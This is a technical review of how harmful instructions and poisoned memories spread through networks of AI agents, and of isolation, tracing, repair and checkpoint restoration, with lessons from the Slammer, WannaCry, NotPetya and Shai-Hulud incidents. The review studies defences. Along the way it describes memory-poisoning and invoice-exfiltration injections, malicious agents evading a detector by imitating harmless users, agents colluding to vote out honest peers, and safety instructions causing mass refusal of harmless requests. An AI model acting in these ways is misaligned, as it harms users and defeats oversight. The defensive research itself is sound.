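Some defences, such as the sandbox that stopped the infection in *AgentWorm*, are in place before any message arrives. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard must analyse messages before they can act, and Zhou and colleagues list the need to observe at least one round of dialogue as a limitation.

Much of the spread can happen within one round. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) tracked what agents privately believed while attackers argued with them in a group discussion. With five of the six AI models, half of the eventual infections happened within one round. About 80% happened by the fourth round, and few agents later changed back.

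The agents also often did not express their new beliefs. Only about a third of the turns in which an agent was infected could be identified from the transcripts, which is a problem for any defence that relies on reading messages. By the formula in the worm section, a detector that caught a third of infected agents, even instantly, could contain an outbreak only if R were below 1.5. Agents speak more than once, so a detector would have further chances to catch an infected agent, but by then the agent may have infected others.

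Isolation can also change how the remaining agents behave. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) simulated groups of malicious agents on a social network, where a detector banned the ones it found every 10 time steps. After seeing others banned, the remaining agents copied the style of harmless users, and the detector gradually caught a smaller share of them. These agents were designed to be malicious, whereas an agent that spreads an honest mistake has no reason to hide it.

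### Isolating the source before and after others have read its output

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing containment delay. It compares several responses to the same fault, with the alarm sounding either early or late. The alarm always identified the fault correctly, so the results show what each response can achieve with perfect detection.

One test used a smart-home service in which a planning agent supplied a schedule with a wrong entry. An assistant read the schedule into memory that persisted between requests, then used it to answer questions and switch a lamp. An early alarm came before the assistant read the schedule, and a late one came 15 seconds after it started serving requests. A separate agent controlled other devices and never read the schedule.

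| Response | Wrong lamp commands after an early alarm | Wrong lamp commands after a late alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13 |
| Block the planner's faulty schedule | 0 | 13 |
| Cut the planner's outgoing links, as G-Safeguard does | 17 | 11 |
| Stop the planner's whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 |
| Trace who used the schedule and pause them | 0 | 0 |

The figures are averages over five runs. The late column starts lower because about seven wrong commands had already gone through before the alarm.

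Blocking the schedule worked perfectly after an early alarm but had no effect after a late one. Cutting the planner's links did little in either case, presumably because the planner had already supplied the schedule. After the late alarm, all the remaining wrong commands would come from the assistant.

The pattern held in a larger set of 54 runs, with seven agents working through different tasks. Cutting the source's links prevented all further harm in 12 runs, and blocking its output did so in 3. Tracing the faulty data forward and pausing everything it had reached did so in all 54. Airlock, the system Zhan and colleagues built, makes this tracing possible by recording what each agent reads, including files, a route that message graphs miss.

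Airlock also has a more selective response that blocks only the actions that could do harm. In the smart-home test, it withdrew the assistant's permission to switch the lamp but still allowed the assistant to answer questions. This protected the lamp, but the assistant kept giving wrong answers based on the schedule. An operator who cares about false beliefs as well as harmful actions would need the stricter response.

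Zhan and colleagues also delayed the isolation commands. With the selective response, the median time to confirmed containment rose from 0.12 seconds with no added delay to 1.15 seconds with a one-second delay and 6.17 seconds with a four-second delay. No harmful actions got through, because Airlock accounts for the delay when it chooses what to block. A version that ignored the delay let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs with a four-second delay.

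A much longer delay arose by accident when the researchers expanded the system to 63 agents on as many as 63 logical sites. The central controller couldn't keep up with the incoming records and fell up to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs then avoided further harm. Tracing everything an agent has touched works only if the controller processes the records faster than the problem spreads.

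Sometimes an alarm identifies only a symptom, such as the wrong output of a downstream agent. In 36 such runs, the researchers started containment from the agent that showed the symptom, which was never the source. This contained the problem in 27 runs but failed in all nine runs of one workflow, where the source had also fed other branches that the symptom didn't reveal.

None of these responses repaired the assistant. When the alarm came late, the wrong schedule was already in the assistant's memory, so it gave no correct answers under any response.

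These tests provide limited evidence about outbreaks. Most used simple scripted workers instead of language models, although Airlock also prevented all further harm in a physical smart home run by several current AI models. Zhan and colleagues counted harmful actions rather than newly infected agents, and planned only two alarm times. No experiment considered here isolated infected agents after different delays and counted how many others became infected.

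### Response times for a single agent

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, measured how long an agent takes to notice and deal with its own incidents. The agents ran on GPT-5 and wrote code, did household tasks in a simulation or used a web browser. All the tests involved single agents, so they provide no direct evidence about spread.

AIR uses rules written in ordinary language. Each rule names the tool that triggers it, defines what counts as an incident and sets out the response. For example, a rule might cover the copying of a sensitive file to an unprotected folder and require the agent to delete the copy. After each use of the tool, the agent checks whether the incident has occurred. If it has, the agent repairs the damage, stops the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

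| Type of agent | Checking for an incident | Containing and repairing it | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7 seconds | 11 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Household | 9 seconds | 22 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Browser | 12 seconds | 26 seconds | 36 seconds |

Checking and repair together took about 17, 31 and 38 seconds in the three cases. If an infected agent infected another every 30 seconds until the repair was complete, it would infect an average of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3 others, respectively. These estimates are optimistic because the times are measured from when a rule triggers, and an agent may have been infected for much longer before it does something that a rule covers.

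The new rule might be more useful in a network than the repair. As with the content filters tested against Code Red, one detection could protect every agent that receives the rule, though Xiao and colleagues didn't test sharing rules between agents. The rule also describes a type of behaviour instead of an exact text, so rewording might not defeat it. The code agent had its rule about 67 seconds after the check began, and the household agent had its rule after about 125 seconds.

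AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own actions. Xiao and colleagues note that this judgment becomes less reliable on complex tasks. It could fail completely if the agent has adopted a harmful goal and no longer classifies its harmful actions as incidents.

### What isolation and suspicion cost

The simplest drawback of containment is lost work. In the 54 runs by Zhan and colleagues, stopping every task that might depend on the faulty agent prevented further harm but preserved a median of only 38% of the healthy work at risk. Pausing only what the fault had reached preserved 83%, and the selective response preserved all of it. The selective response had the clearest advantage when the fault spread aggressively. It then preserved 100% of healthy work, while pausing preserved 54%. Otherwise the two were often similar, and pausing needed fewer than half as many control messages.

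AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks, but its checks made the agents take about 40% longer. The browser result is weak evidence because the agent completed only eight of the 35 tasks.

Making agents more suspicious can reduce cooperation. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents started a legitimate project, one received a malicious instruction intended to cause an explosion. The researchers tried two kinds of defence, safety instructions and a "vaccine" (a false memory of having handled a malicious request safely). Neither isolated any agents. Each came in a passive form, which only taught agents to refuse, and an active form, which also taught them to warn the others.

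The researchers measured the drawbacks separately by asking agents to do odd but harmless things. The figures below are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 87% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

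Instructions made the laboratory safer but led agents to refuse many harmless requests. In an extreme case, active instructions prevented every explosion with one version of GPT-4o, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 92% to 17%. An agent that refuses another agent's unusual requests is partly isolating that agent, so such instructions can cut healthy links throughout a team.

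The vaccines had no measurable effect on cooperation, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But their protection varied between models. The passive vaccine did not protect GPT-4o mini, and the active one slightly increased the number of explosions with GPT-3.5. With 36 runs per model for each defence, small differences could be due to chance.

False alarms can also make a healthy agent perform worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied interventions in single agents that seemed likely to fail. Nearly all the harm came from intervening in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. A single rollback often made an agent abandon a correct answer and start unnecessary searches, which then triggered more interventions. The paper recommends waiting until at least the third step to intervene.

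That advice conflicts with the need to isolate infected agents within the first round or two. Holding an agent's outgoing messages might avoid the conflict, because the operator can do this without telling the agent it has made a mistake. If the alarm is false, the operator can release the messages with only a delay.

Telling the agent that it made an error is riskier. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents falsely accused of errors sometimes undid correct work. Requiring agents to find new, checkable evidence before deleting or reversing verified work reduced all seven measures of harmful responses to false accusations by more than half.

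### When agents decide whom to isolate

The active defences in the laboratory experiment let agents warn one another. In one run illustrated by Peigné and colleagues, the first agent followed the malicious instruction, but other agents flagged its message as suspicious and alerted the rest, which contained the attack. No operator had to notice the attack, so this defence could be much faster than waiting for a person to act.

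But infected agents can send warnings too. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes an attack called targeted suppression, in which several malicious agents keep casting doubt on one healthy agent, whether or not it is right, until the group stops trusting it. If the group can vote to isolate a member, the attackers could vote out the agent most likely to expose them. The infected agents in *Mind Viruses* that planned to lock out a colleague came up with a similar idea without being told to.

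An attacker can also frame a healthy agent by getting it to carry out the harmful step. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) considers a compromised agent that does this. A log would correctly show that the healthy agent carried out the step, but isolating that agent would leave the compromised one free to recruit another.

A separate monitor avoids some of these problems, because infected agents can't vote on its decisions. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) tested one against attackers that knew the network's layout and how the monitor scored agents. The monitor still correctly identified malicious agents in 81–82% of cases. Even when it missed the attacker, isolating the agents most vulnerable to manipulation limited the damage to the network's answers.

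That monitor looks for agents whose scores differ from the majority's, which makes sense while most agents are healthy. Once an infection has reached most of the network, the healthy agents stand out, and the monitor could start isolating them instead.

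## Tests of tracing and cleaning contaminated memory

In the smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, isolation stopped the wrong lamp commands but left the wrong schedule in the assistant's memory. To make such an agent usable again, an operator has to find everything that came from the infection, remove or correct it, and redo the work that depended on it.

Contamination is much easier to trace if the harness records every message, file and memory entry, along with which agent wrote it, when, and what that agent had read beforehand. An operator can then start from one harmful item and work backward to its source and forward to everything made from it.

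### A note and its summary

Suppose the hidden instruction in the earlier example tells agents to email copies of invoices to an outside address. At minute 2, agent A saves this as team policy in the shared folder. At minute 6, B summarises the folder, including the invoice policy, the payment deadlines and the supplier contacts. C reads the summary, builds a payment calendar from the deadlines and emails an invoice to the outside address. At minute 10, the operator deletes A's note, but at minute 12, D reads B's summary and starts emailing invoices too.

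Searching for the note's wording could miss the summary, but a record of what B had read would lead straight to it.

| Item | Written by | Made from | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on invoices | A | The outside document | Delete it |
| Summary of policies | B | A's note and two harmless notes | Rewrite it from the two harmless notes |
| Payment calendar | C | The deadlines in B's summary | Check it and keep it |
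| Email with an invoice | C | The invoice policy in B's summary | Warn the people affected, since nobody can unsend it |

The operator also has to reset B, C and D, which still have the instruction in their contexts. Deleting everything that came from A's note would be simpler, but the team would lose a correct calendar and two useful sets of facts.

Besides summaries, deleted content can survive in logs, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and learned skills, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state. The survey also describes a test by Kwon, RECLAIM, in which keeping an outdated conclusion without its source was worse than having an empty memory, because the agent could no longer correct the conclusion.

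### How complete the record has to be

An agent may read dozens of items before it writes one, so treating them all as sources would mark much sound work as suspect. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this record an operator needs. A simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored its answers to yes-or-no questions to use in answering later questions. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived.

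When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion based on it in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly, compared with 99.6% once they had also removed the conclusion. The longer they waited before correcting a fact, the more conclusions the assistant built on it.

But only about a quarter of the conclusions that traced back to a corrected fact were wrong. If a supplier qualifies by passing either of two inspections, and the records show that it passed both, finding that one record is false doesn't change the conclusion that it qualifies.

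The researchers then had a language model record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, this shorter record contained about half of the true links. Tracing those links still found at least 95% of the wrong conclusions, while tracing the same number of randomly chosen links found only about two-thirds. The shorter record worked because the memories in it were nearly always enough to establish the conclusion alone, so changing any other memory couldn't overturn it. It also roughly halved the number of conclusions the assistant had to work out again.

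These were honest errors and conclusions that followed fixed rules. In a second test, which used chains of lookups, nearly every link mattered, so a shorter record saved little. An infected agent might also omit the harmful source from its own account. A log kept by the harness, like the one Airlock uses, doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

### Withdrawing everything first

Other agents may read suspect items during tracing and checking. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by withdrawing everything derived from a bad item before examining any of it. It then tries to rebuild each withdrawn item from sources that are still sound. It puts the new version back into use only if that version passes a check and everything it depends on has passed too.

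The researchers compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, using records of agents that used tools and carried out long tasks. After a source was deleted, corrected or replaced, the six systems left 70–94% of the affected items available to agents, while MemoRepair left none. That result follows from the design, because the tests assumed a complete record of which items had influenced which. In practice, a link missing from that record could leave a harmful copy in use.

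Little could be recovered after deletion, the case closest to removing an infection. MemoRepair restored only 22% of the items it classed as repairable in one set of records and 5% in the other. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only 25% and 6%. Many items needed the deleted source as an input. When the researchers supplied a corrected source instead, recovery rose to 45% and 33%.

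### Repairing the source and replaying the rest

*PropGuard* combines tracing with repair in a team of agents. It waits until the agents have finished several rounds of discussion, then works through the history as follows:

1. It builds a graph in which each point is one agent in one round. Links run to the same agent's next round and to any agent that used its messages.
2. A classifier scores each point from the agent's reply and picks the three most suspicious.
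3. A small language model explores outward from those three. It can see each agent's memory, tool results and incoming messages as well as its replies.
4. A second language model decides which of the points are harmful. Any harmful point with no harmful point leading to it counts as a source.
5. PropGuard repairs each source by suppressing an instruction, cleaning a memory entry, or regenerating a tool result or reply. It then reruns every later step that the source could have affected.

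The researchers tested the defence on GPT-4o-mini agents in four network layouts under five attacks. In all 20 combinations of layout and attack, it left fewer agents compromised than any of seven other defences. The table shows the share of agents compromised in random networks.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to commonsense questions | 45% | 27% | 29% | 18% |
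| Wrong answers to general knowledge questions | 44% | 19% | 18% | 12% |
| Wrong answers to maths problems | 27% | 26% | 22% | 6% |
| Malicious tool output | 48% | 25% | 18% | 7% |
| Poisoned memory | 46% | 18% | 12% | 8% |

PropGuard's lead over INFA-Guard is less certain than it looks in the table. When INFA-Guard's own researchers tested it on the same type of network and AI model, it did better against the tool and memory attacks than PropGuard does in the table.

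Comparing different versions of PropGuard avoids this problem. One version found harmful points in the same way but cut them off instead of repairing and replaying. With that version, the team as a whole withstood 77–87% of attacks, compared with 83–97% for the full system. Hiding the agents' memories and tool results from the search did more damage, roughly doubling or tripling the share of agents compromised, so an operator who logs only messages between agents would lose much of the benefit.

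PropGuard can also recover when it initially flags the wrong agents. In one memory attack, the three highest suspicion scores all belonged to honest agents that the attackers had misled. The search still traced the problem back to every attacker, though it also wrongly included one healthy agent. This did little harm because PropGuard only regenerated that agent's reply. After the repair, the team gave the correct answer.

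Replaying also makes delay less harmful. PropGuard's results stayed stable when the attack ran for more rounds before the repair, while undefended teams quickly got worse. But these agents only answered questions, so rerunning a step had no consequences outside the discussion. In the invoice example, replaying C's work would produce a clean calendar but would not recall the invoice already sent to a stranger.

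### Why cleaning often deletes too much

While PropGuard cleans agents from outside, *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can clean their own memories. The researchers wrote 310 cases and ran each on all 24 combinations of two harnesses (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three AI models.

In one case, an attacker tells a home assistant that it should always share device faults, camera details and network information with an after-sales group without asking. Later, the homeowner asks for a routine maintenance summary. The researchers checked how far the harmful instruction got at each stage:

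| Stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent writes something to memory | 91% |
| The harmful instruction is in memory afterwards | 84% |
| The agent recalls it during a later task | 76% |
| The agent adopts it | 54% |
| The agent completes the harmful action | 50% |

For each case in which the instruction reached memory, the researchers also asked a separate copy of the agent to clean up its memory. The agent succeeded only if it removed or neutralised the harmful instruction and kept every memory on a list of harmless ones. On average, agents did both in 56.1% of cases.

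| | All required harmless memories kept | Some harmless memories lost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful memory removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Harmful memory left | 6.4% | 7.3% |

In more than two-thirds of the failures, therefore, the agent removed the harmful instruction but also lost something useful. The scoring partly explains this. An agent that deletes broadly will probably remove the one harmful instruction, but it fails if it loses a single required memory. The clean-up request also used the same neutral wording in every case and didn't identify the harmful memory, so the agent had to work out what to remove. When an entry contains both harmful and harmless facts, as B's summary does, deleting it is also easier than rewriting it.

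Removal alone was still too unreliable for a network. If 100 infected agents cleaned themselves at these rates, about 14 would keep the harmful instruction.

Success depended heavily on the full set-up. GPT-5.5 agents with a memory system called A-MEM cleaned up correctly in 93% of cases in OpenClaw but only 24% in Hermes. Agents that recovered well from attacks did not necessarily resist them well. For DeepSeek agents in OpenClaw, switching from the built-in memory to A-MEM raised the rate of successful repairs from 46% to 88% but lowered the rate of completed attacks only from 59% to 56%.

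Each combination of case and configuration ran only once. An AI judge scored most of the results, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. A real clean-up would probably be harder, because the one tested started before the agent had used the harmful instruction, when there were no later summaries, files or other infected agents to find.

### A preprint that reports 78% less spread

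The most direct result on spread comes from *Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system scores each new memory by its author's past reliability and its fit with other memories, then isolates or rewrites suspicious entries and resolves contradictions between them. The researchers tested it in a robot simulator with 60 scenarios, about 214,000 memories and 12,000 poisoned ones. They report that spread between agents fell by 78.1% and that the share of wrong actions fell from 15.6% to 2.3%.

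The 78.1% reduction is in the "coverage" of the paths along which poisoned memories travelled, and the paper doesn't give the coverage before and after. The average length of those paths fell by 63%, from 3.8 steps to 1.4. Neither figure measures how many others each infected agent infected. If that number had fallen by 78.1%, the system could contain any outbreak with an R below about 4.6.

Other details weaken the result. The paper reports that poison reached as many as 11 agents, although each scenario had only four to eight. It doesn't identify the AI model that controlled the agents. It includes no separate tests of isolation, rewriting and conflict resolution, so the contribution of each is unknown.

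The system also flagged 2.3% of harmless memories, or between 4,600 and 4,900 entries in a set this large. If only 0.5% of the memories were poisoned and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the system would flag more than four harmless memories for every poisoned one in the store. The paper claims little effect on the agents' work, but it doesn't report how many harmless memories the system damaged. The preprint is reasonable evidence that filtering and repairing shared memory can reduce harm in a simulation, but the 78.1% figure is too unclear to use in planning a response.

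### What few studies measure

Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed offer a way to roll back an agent's state, while 269 deal with retrieving memories. They found none that reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it used. MemoRepair, which they cite, does report repair rates and resource use, but for planned changes rather than attacks. Ding and colleagues also found almost no work on rolling back several agents together.

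Undiscovered copies are a particular problem. Ding and colleagues describe MEME, a benchmark by Jung and colleagues, in which memory systems scored only 3% on tasks where a change to one entry should have reached the entries that depended on it. Even a thorough search can miss copies. If an outbreak has left 30 copies and the operator has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only 21%. On average, 1.5 copies would remain, and if each infected two more agents, there would be three new infections.

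Reinfection after a clean-up has received even less attention. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence on repairing derived items or on what happens once agents resume learning. They point out that one successful attempt proves that an attack works, whereas proving recovery requires checking everywhere the harmful content could later take effect.

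The tests in this section leave similar gaps. MemSecBench measured lost memories, but only in single agents and without restarting them on new tasks. PropGuard reports how long its system took on short discussions, but not how long it would take to return a working network to service. The time until agents can safely resume work would matter to an operator as much as how many memories survive.

### Restoring the whole network from a checkpoint

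An operator can restore the whole network from a checkpoint saved before the infection instead of searching for every copy. This removes hidden copies as well as known ones, as long as the checkpoint includes every memory, shared store and configuration file. It also discards all legitimate work done since the checkpoint and, like any reset, leaves the agents open to reinfection from the original document.

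Choosing which checkpoint to restore is difficult. Suppose the network saves one at the end of each day. A harmful memory enters on day 3, an agent first acts on it on day 9, and the operator notices on day 10. The last clean checkpoint is from day 2, so restoring it loses up to eight days of work. An operator who assumes the problem began with the first harmful action would restore the day 8 checkpoint, which already contains the harmful memory.

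Harmful actions are a poor guide to when an infection began, because an instruction can sit in memory without visible effect. In MemSecBench, 84% of harmful instructions reached memory but only 50% led to the harmful action in the later task. The creation date of a harmful entry can also mislead, because the entry may be a copy of an older one in another agent's files. The operator needs to find the earliest infection anywhere in the network, and by then the last clean version of the memory may no longer exist. Companies that rebuild their systems after an intrusion have the same problem.

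If an operator restores a system but not the agent's memory, the agent can repeat its mistake. He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, give the example of an agent that wrongly believes a database has crashed and shuts it down. After the operator restores the database, the agent still believes it has crashed and shuts it down again. In their simulation, restoring only the system led to an average of 6.4 repeated faults per incident. The average fell to 0.15 when they also removed the false belief and everything derived from it, then rebuilt the conclusions that had other support. They recorded only one run, so the example is more useful than the numbers.

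The opposite mismatch occurs when a restore returns the agents to an earlier state but leaves the outside world unchanged. Ding and colleagues describe work by Zheng and colleagues on agents that repeat a request after a restore. Because the agent words the request slightly differently, the outside service treats it as new and may send a payment twice. A restore can also revive a permission that the agent had already used up. To prevent this, the system must record irreversible actions outside the checkpoint and reuse their results instead of repeating the actions.

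Selective cleaning keeps anything that nobody has flagged, so a gap in the records can leave a harmful copy in use. A full restore discards everything written after the checkpoint, including legitimate work. An operator can reduce that loss by checking the later work and adding back what passes. Selective cleaning should lose less when the records are good and the infection is recent. Restoring from well before the first suspected infection is safer when the records are poor or a missed copy could cause serious harm.

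## What companies have learned from containing worms and intruders

Companies have long had to decide how much of a compromised network to isolate, clean or rebuild. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It replaces a version from 2012, when most incidents were narrow in scope and companies usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

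### Where isolating one machine fits

The guidance groups the work under the headings Detect, Respond and Recover. Respond covers both containment and eradication, which gives four stages:

1. Detection: staff and software monitor networks, computers and accounts, and judge whether unusual events amount to an incident.
2. Containment: staff stop the incident from expanding.
3. Eradication: they delete malware, disable accounts the intruder has used and fix the weaknesses that let the intruder in.
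4. Recovery: they restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them, change passwords, and check the results before putting anything back into use.

Isolating one machine belongs to the second stage. Nelson and colleagues suggest that security software could do this automatically by moving an infected computer to a separate network for repair. Eradication then requires staff to identify every affected machine, so they should look for signs of the intruder on other likely targets as well as on known ones. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is watching. An operator who isolates only the first agent detected runs the same risk.

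Some companies delay containment to watch an intruder and collect evidence. According to the guidance, this is dangerous because the intruder may use the time to reach other systems.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adapts the older NIST sequence to catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside human control. He divides the response into containment and "threat neutralization", and argues that lifting containment before neutralising the threat brings back the conditions that existed before containment. Similarly, the simulated worm survived ten-second quarantines because its hosts were still infected when released.

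### Slammer: a good filter that came too late

The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft database software on January 25, 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. By the 1/b rule from the worm models, a defence would have had to isolate each machine within about 12 seconds of infection. Network congestion soon slowed the worm, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

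The worm spread so fast because it fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected machine could send copies as quickly as its internet connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. Slammer was very easy to filter because its packets were distinctive and few important services used the port, or numbered channel, that it attacked. The filters relieved congested networks but did not limit the number of infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

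They also say a quieter worm could have been worse. If Slammer had stopped sending copies after ten minutes, it could have stayed dormant on at least 75,000 machines. Identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and investigators might never have found many of the machines. The agents in *AgentWorm* that passed on an instruction without carrying out the harmful action present a similar problem.

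### WannaCry: one domain name halted it

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. It spread by itself through a weakness in Windows file sharing. On May 12, 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, on how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

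Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped the WannaCry worm without meaning to. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he explains that he ran a sample of the worm and saw it try to contact an unregistered internet domain. He registered the domain to track infected machines, as he often did with others. Each copy of WannaCry tried to connect to this domain before doing anything else, and shut down if the connection succeeded. Otherwise, it encrypted the computer's files and went on to look for other machines.

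Hutchins thinks the check was meant to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer every request as though the domain existed. Once the domain did exist, every new copy shut down as if it were running in one of those systems.

| UK time, May 12 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9:00 am | Copies of WannaCry start looking up the domain |
| Late morning | The first NHS trusts report problems |
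| 1:06 pm | NHS England's emergency team receives its first notification |
| After 2:30 pm | Hutchins obtains a sample and registers the domain |
| 4:00 pm | NHS England declares a major incident |
| After 6:23 pm | Hutchins finds out that the registration has stopped the worm |
| 6:45 pm | NHS England decides to lead the response |

The National Audit Office says the worm was stopped in the evening, but Hutchins says the domain was working before then, although its effect was still unknown. At first, an employee who had read the code told him that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. He settled the question by running the worm twice, once with the domain reachable and once with it blocked.

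The health service took more than five and a half hours from the first notification to decide who was in charge. It had a plan for cyber attacks but had never rehearsed it locally. If agents infect one another every few minutes, a response that needs a similar chain of decisions will start only after many rounds of infection.

The domain stopped only one version of the worm, and it did not unlock files or repair computers. Hutchins warned that someone could remove the check. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that used a different domain. Check Point registered that domain too, and was receiving about one connection a second from machines that would otherwise have lost their files. A lasting fix required patching. Microsoft had released a patch for most of the affected machines two months before the attack. By the evening of May 14, 44% of family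 doctors' practices in England had applied the necessary patches.

### What precautionary isolation did to hospitals

WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption but were not counted as infected. A few of their devices may have been infected.

Part of this disruption came from isolation. Without central instructions, some trusts shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and some disconnected from the national health network. Others lost access to patient records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust that had shut down. Staff had to use pen and paper for work they normally did on computers. NHS England estimated that the attack led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, but it didn't separate cancellations caused by infection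 from those caused by precautions.

Shutting down email probably prevented few infections, because NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, found no case of WannaCry spreading through the NHS email system. The shutdown also stopped trusts from receiving instructions, and staff shared information by phone and WhatsApp instead. For a network of agents, this suggests finding out which routes the infection uses before cutting all of them, if there is time. It also suggests giving operators a way to stop and instruct agents that doesn't rely on the agents' own messages.

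Disconnecting the older machines in advance would have been more useful. Some hospital scanners ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched regularly, and the National Audit Office says trusts could have protected them by separating them from the rest of the network. The equivalent for agents would be to restrict, before any outbreak, the ones known to be easily persuaded.

### NotPetya: when a company has to rebuild

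NotPetya struck the shipping company Maersk on June 27, 2017. It collected login details from infected machines and used them to enter others. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, an account by Deloitte, one of the firms that helped with the recovery, reports more than 60,000 infected PCs across offices, ports and ships in over 120 countries.

Maersk had lost almost its entire Windows network, so isolating individual machines was no longer much use. It had backups, and its Linux systems and mainframes were unaffected. But the index to the backups was on an infected server, as Adam Banks, the company's former security chief, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

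Maersk also needed a clean copy of its Active Directory, the database that records a company's Windows accounts and what each one may access. It found one on a server in Lagos, which escaped the attack only because a 48-hour power cut had already taken it offline. An employee removed the hard drive, and the company jet collected the employee and the drive. An operator of agents could get the same protection deliberately by keeping at least one copy of the agents' memories, skills and configuration where no agent can change it.

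Accounts differ on how long the rebuild took. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes the chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Deloitte says rebuilding the entire system took five weeks. Banks's timeline in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* lists only 2,000 new laptops among the work done on days four to nine. Ten days is probably how long it took to make the main systems usable again, since 45,000 finished PCs would be hard to reconcile with Banks's timeline.

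The order of work was similar in all the accounts. In the first three days, Maersk designed a more secure Windows set-up and retrieved the Lagos copy. It then rebuilt the Active Directory and began producing new machines. Meanwhile, Deloitte analysed the malware to learn how to keep it out of the rebuilt systems, and its staff checked more than 1,200 new servers in ten days. Without that work, the malware might have infected each new machine as soon as someone connected it.

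### Why isolation leaves stolen credentials usable

Suppose an administrator logs in to an employee's laptop to fix a fault, and malware on the laptop copies the administrator's password. The malware sends the password to an intruder at 10:00, and the company isolates the laptop at 10:10. At 10:20, the intruder uses the password to log in to a file server from a different computer. The isolation worked as intended, but it didn't prevent this login because the file server checks the password, not the laptop.

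A single machine can expose many people's credentials. Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking, describes a tool called Mimikatz that could show the username and password of everyone who had logged in to a Windows computer since it last restarted. If 200 employees had logged in to a shared server in that time, the company would have to change all 200 passwords as well as isolate the server.

An employee who changes a password on an infected computer may reveal the new one to the intruder, so the change has to happen on a clean machine. The company may also have to cancel active sessions and access tokens, which can keep working after a password change.

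NIST's guidance lists disabling accounts under eradication and changing passwords under recovery, both of which come after containment. When an intruder uses stolen credentials to spread, waiting until then would leave the main route open during containment.

### Shai-Hulud: stolen permission to publish

The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 spread through npm, a public registry where JavaScript developers publish packages of code for others to build on. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched for tokens that let the developer publish to the registry. It used any it found to release infected versions of the developer's own packages, which other developers then installed.

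*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites figures from the security company Datadog for Shai-Hulud 2.0, a version of the worm identified in November 2025. It compromised 796 packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. It posted stolen credentials in public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub and had no central server that defenders could shut down.

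Isolating a developer's infected laptop would leave the infected packages in the registry, and the stolen tokens would still work. To stop the spread, the registry has to withdraw the packages, and each affected developer has to revoke tokens and check for infected copies elsewhere. No single company controls all these steps. A skill in a public marketplace spreads between agents in much the same way.

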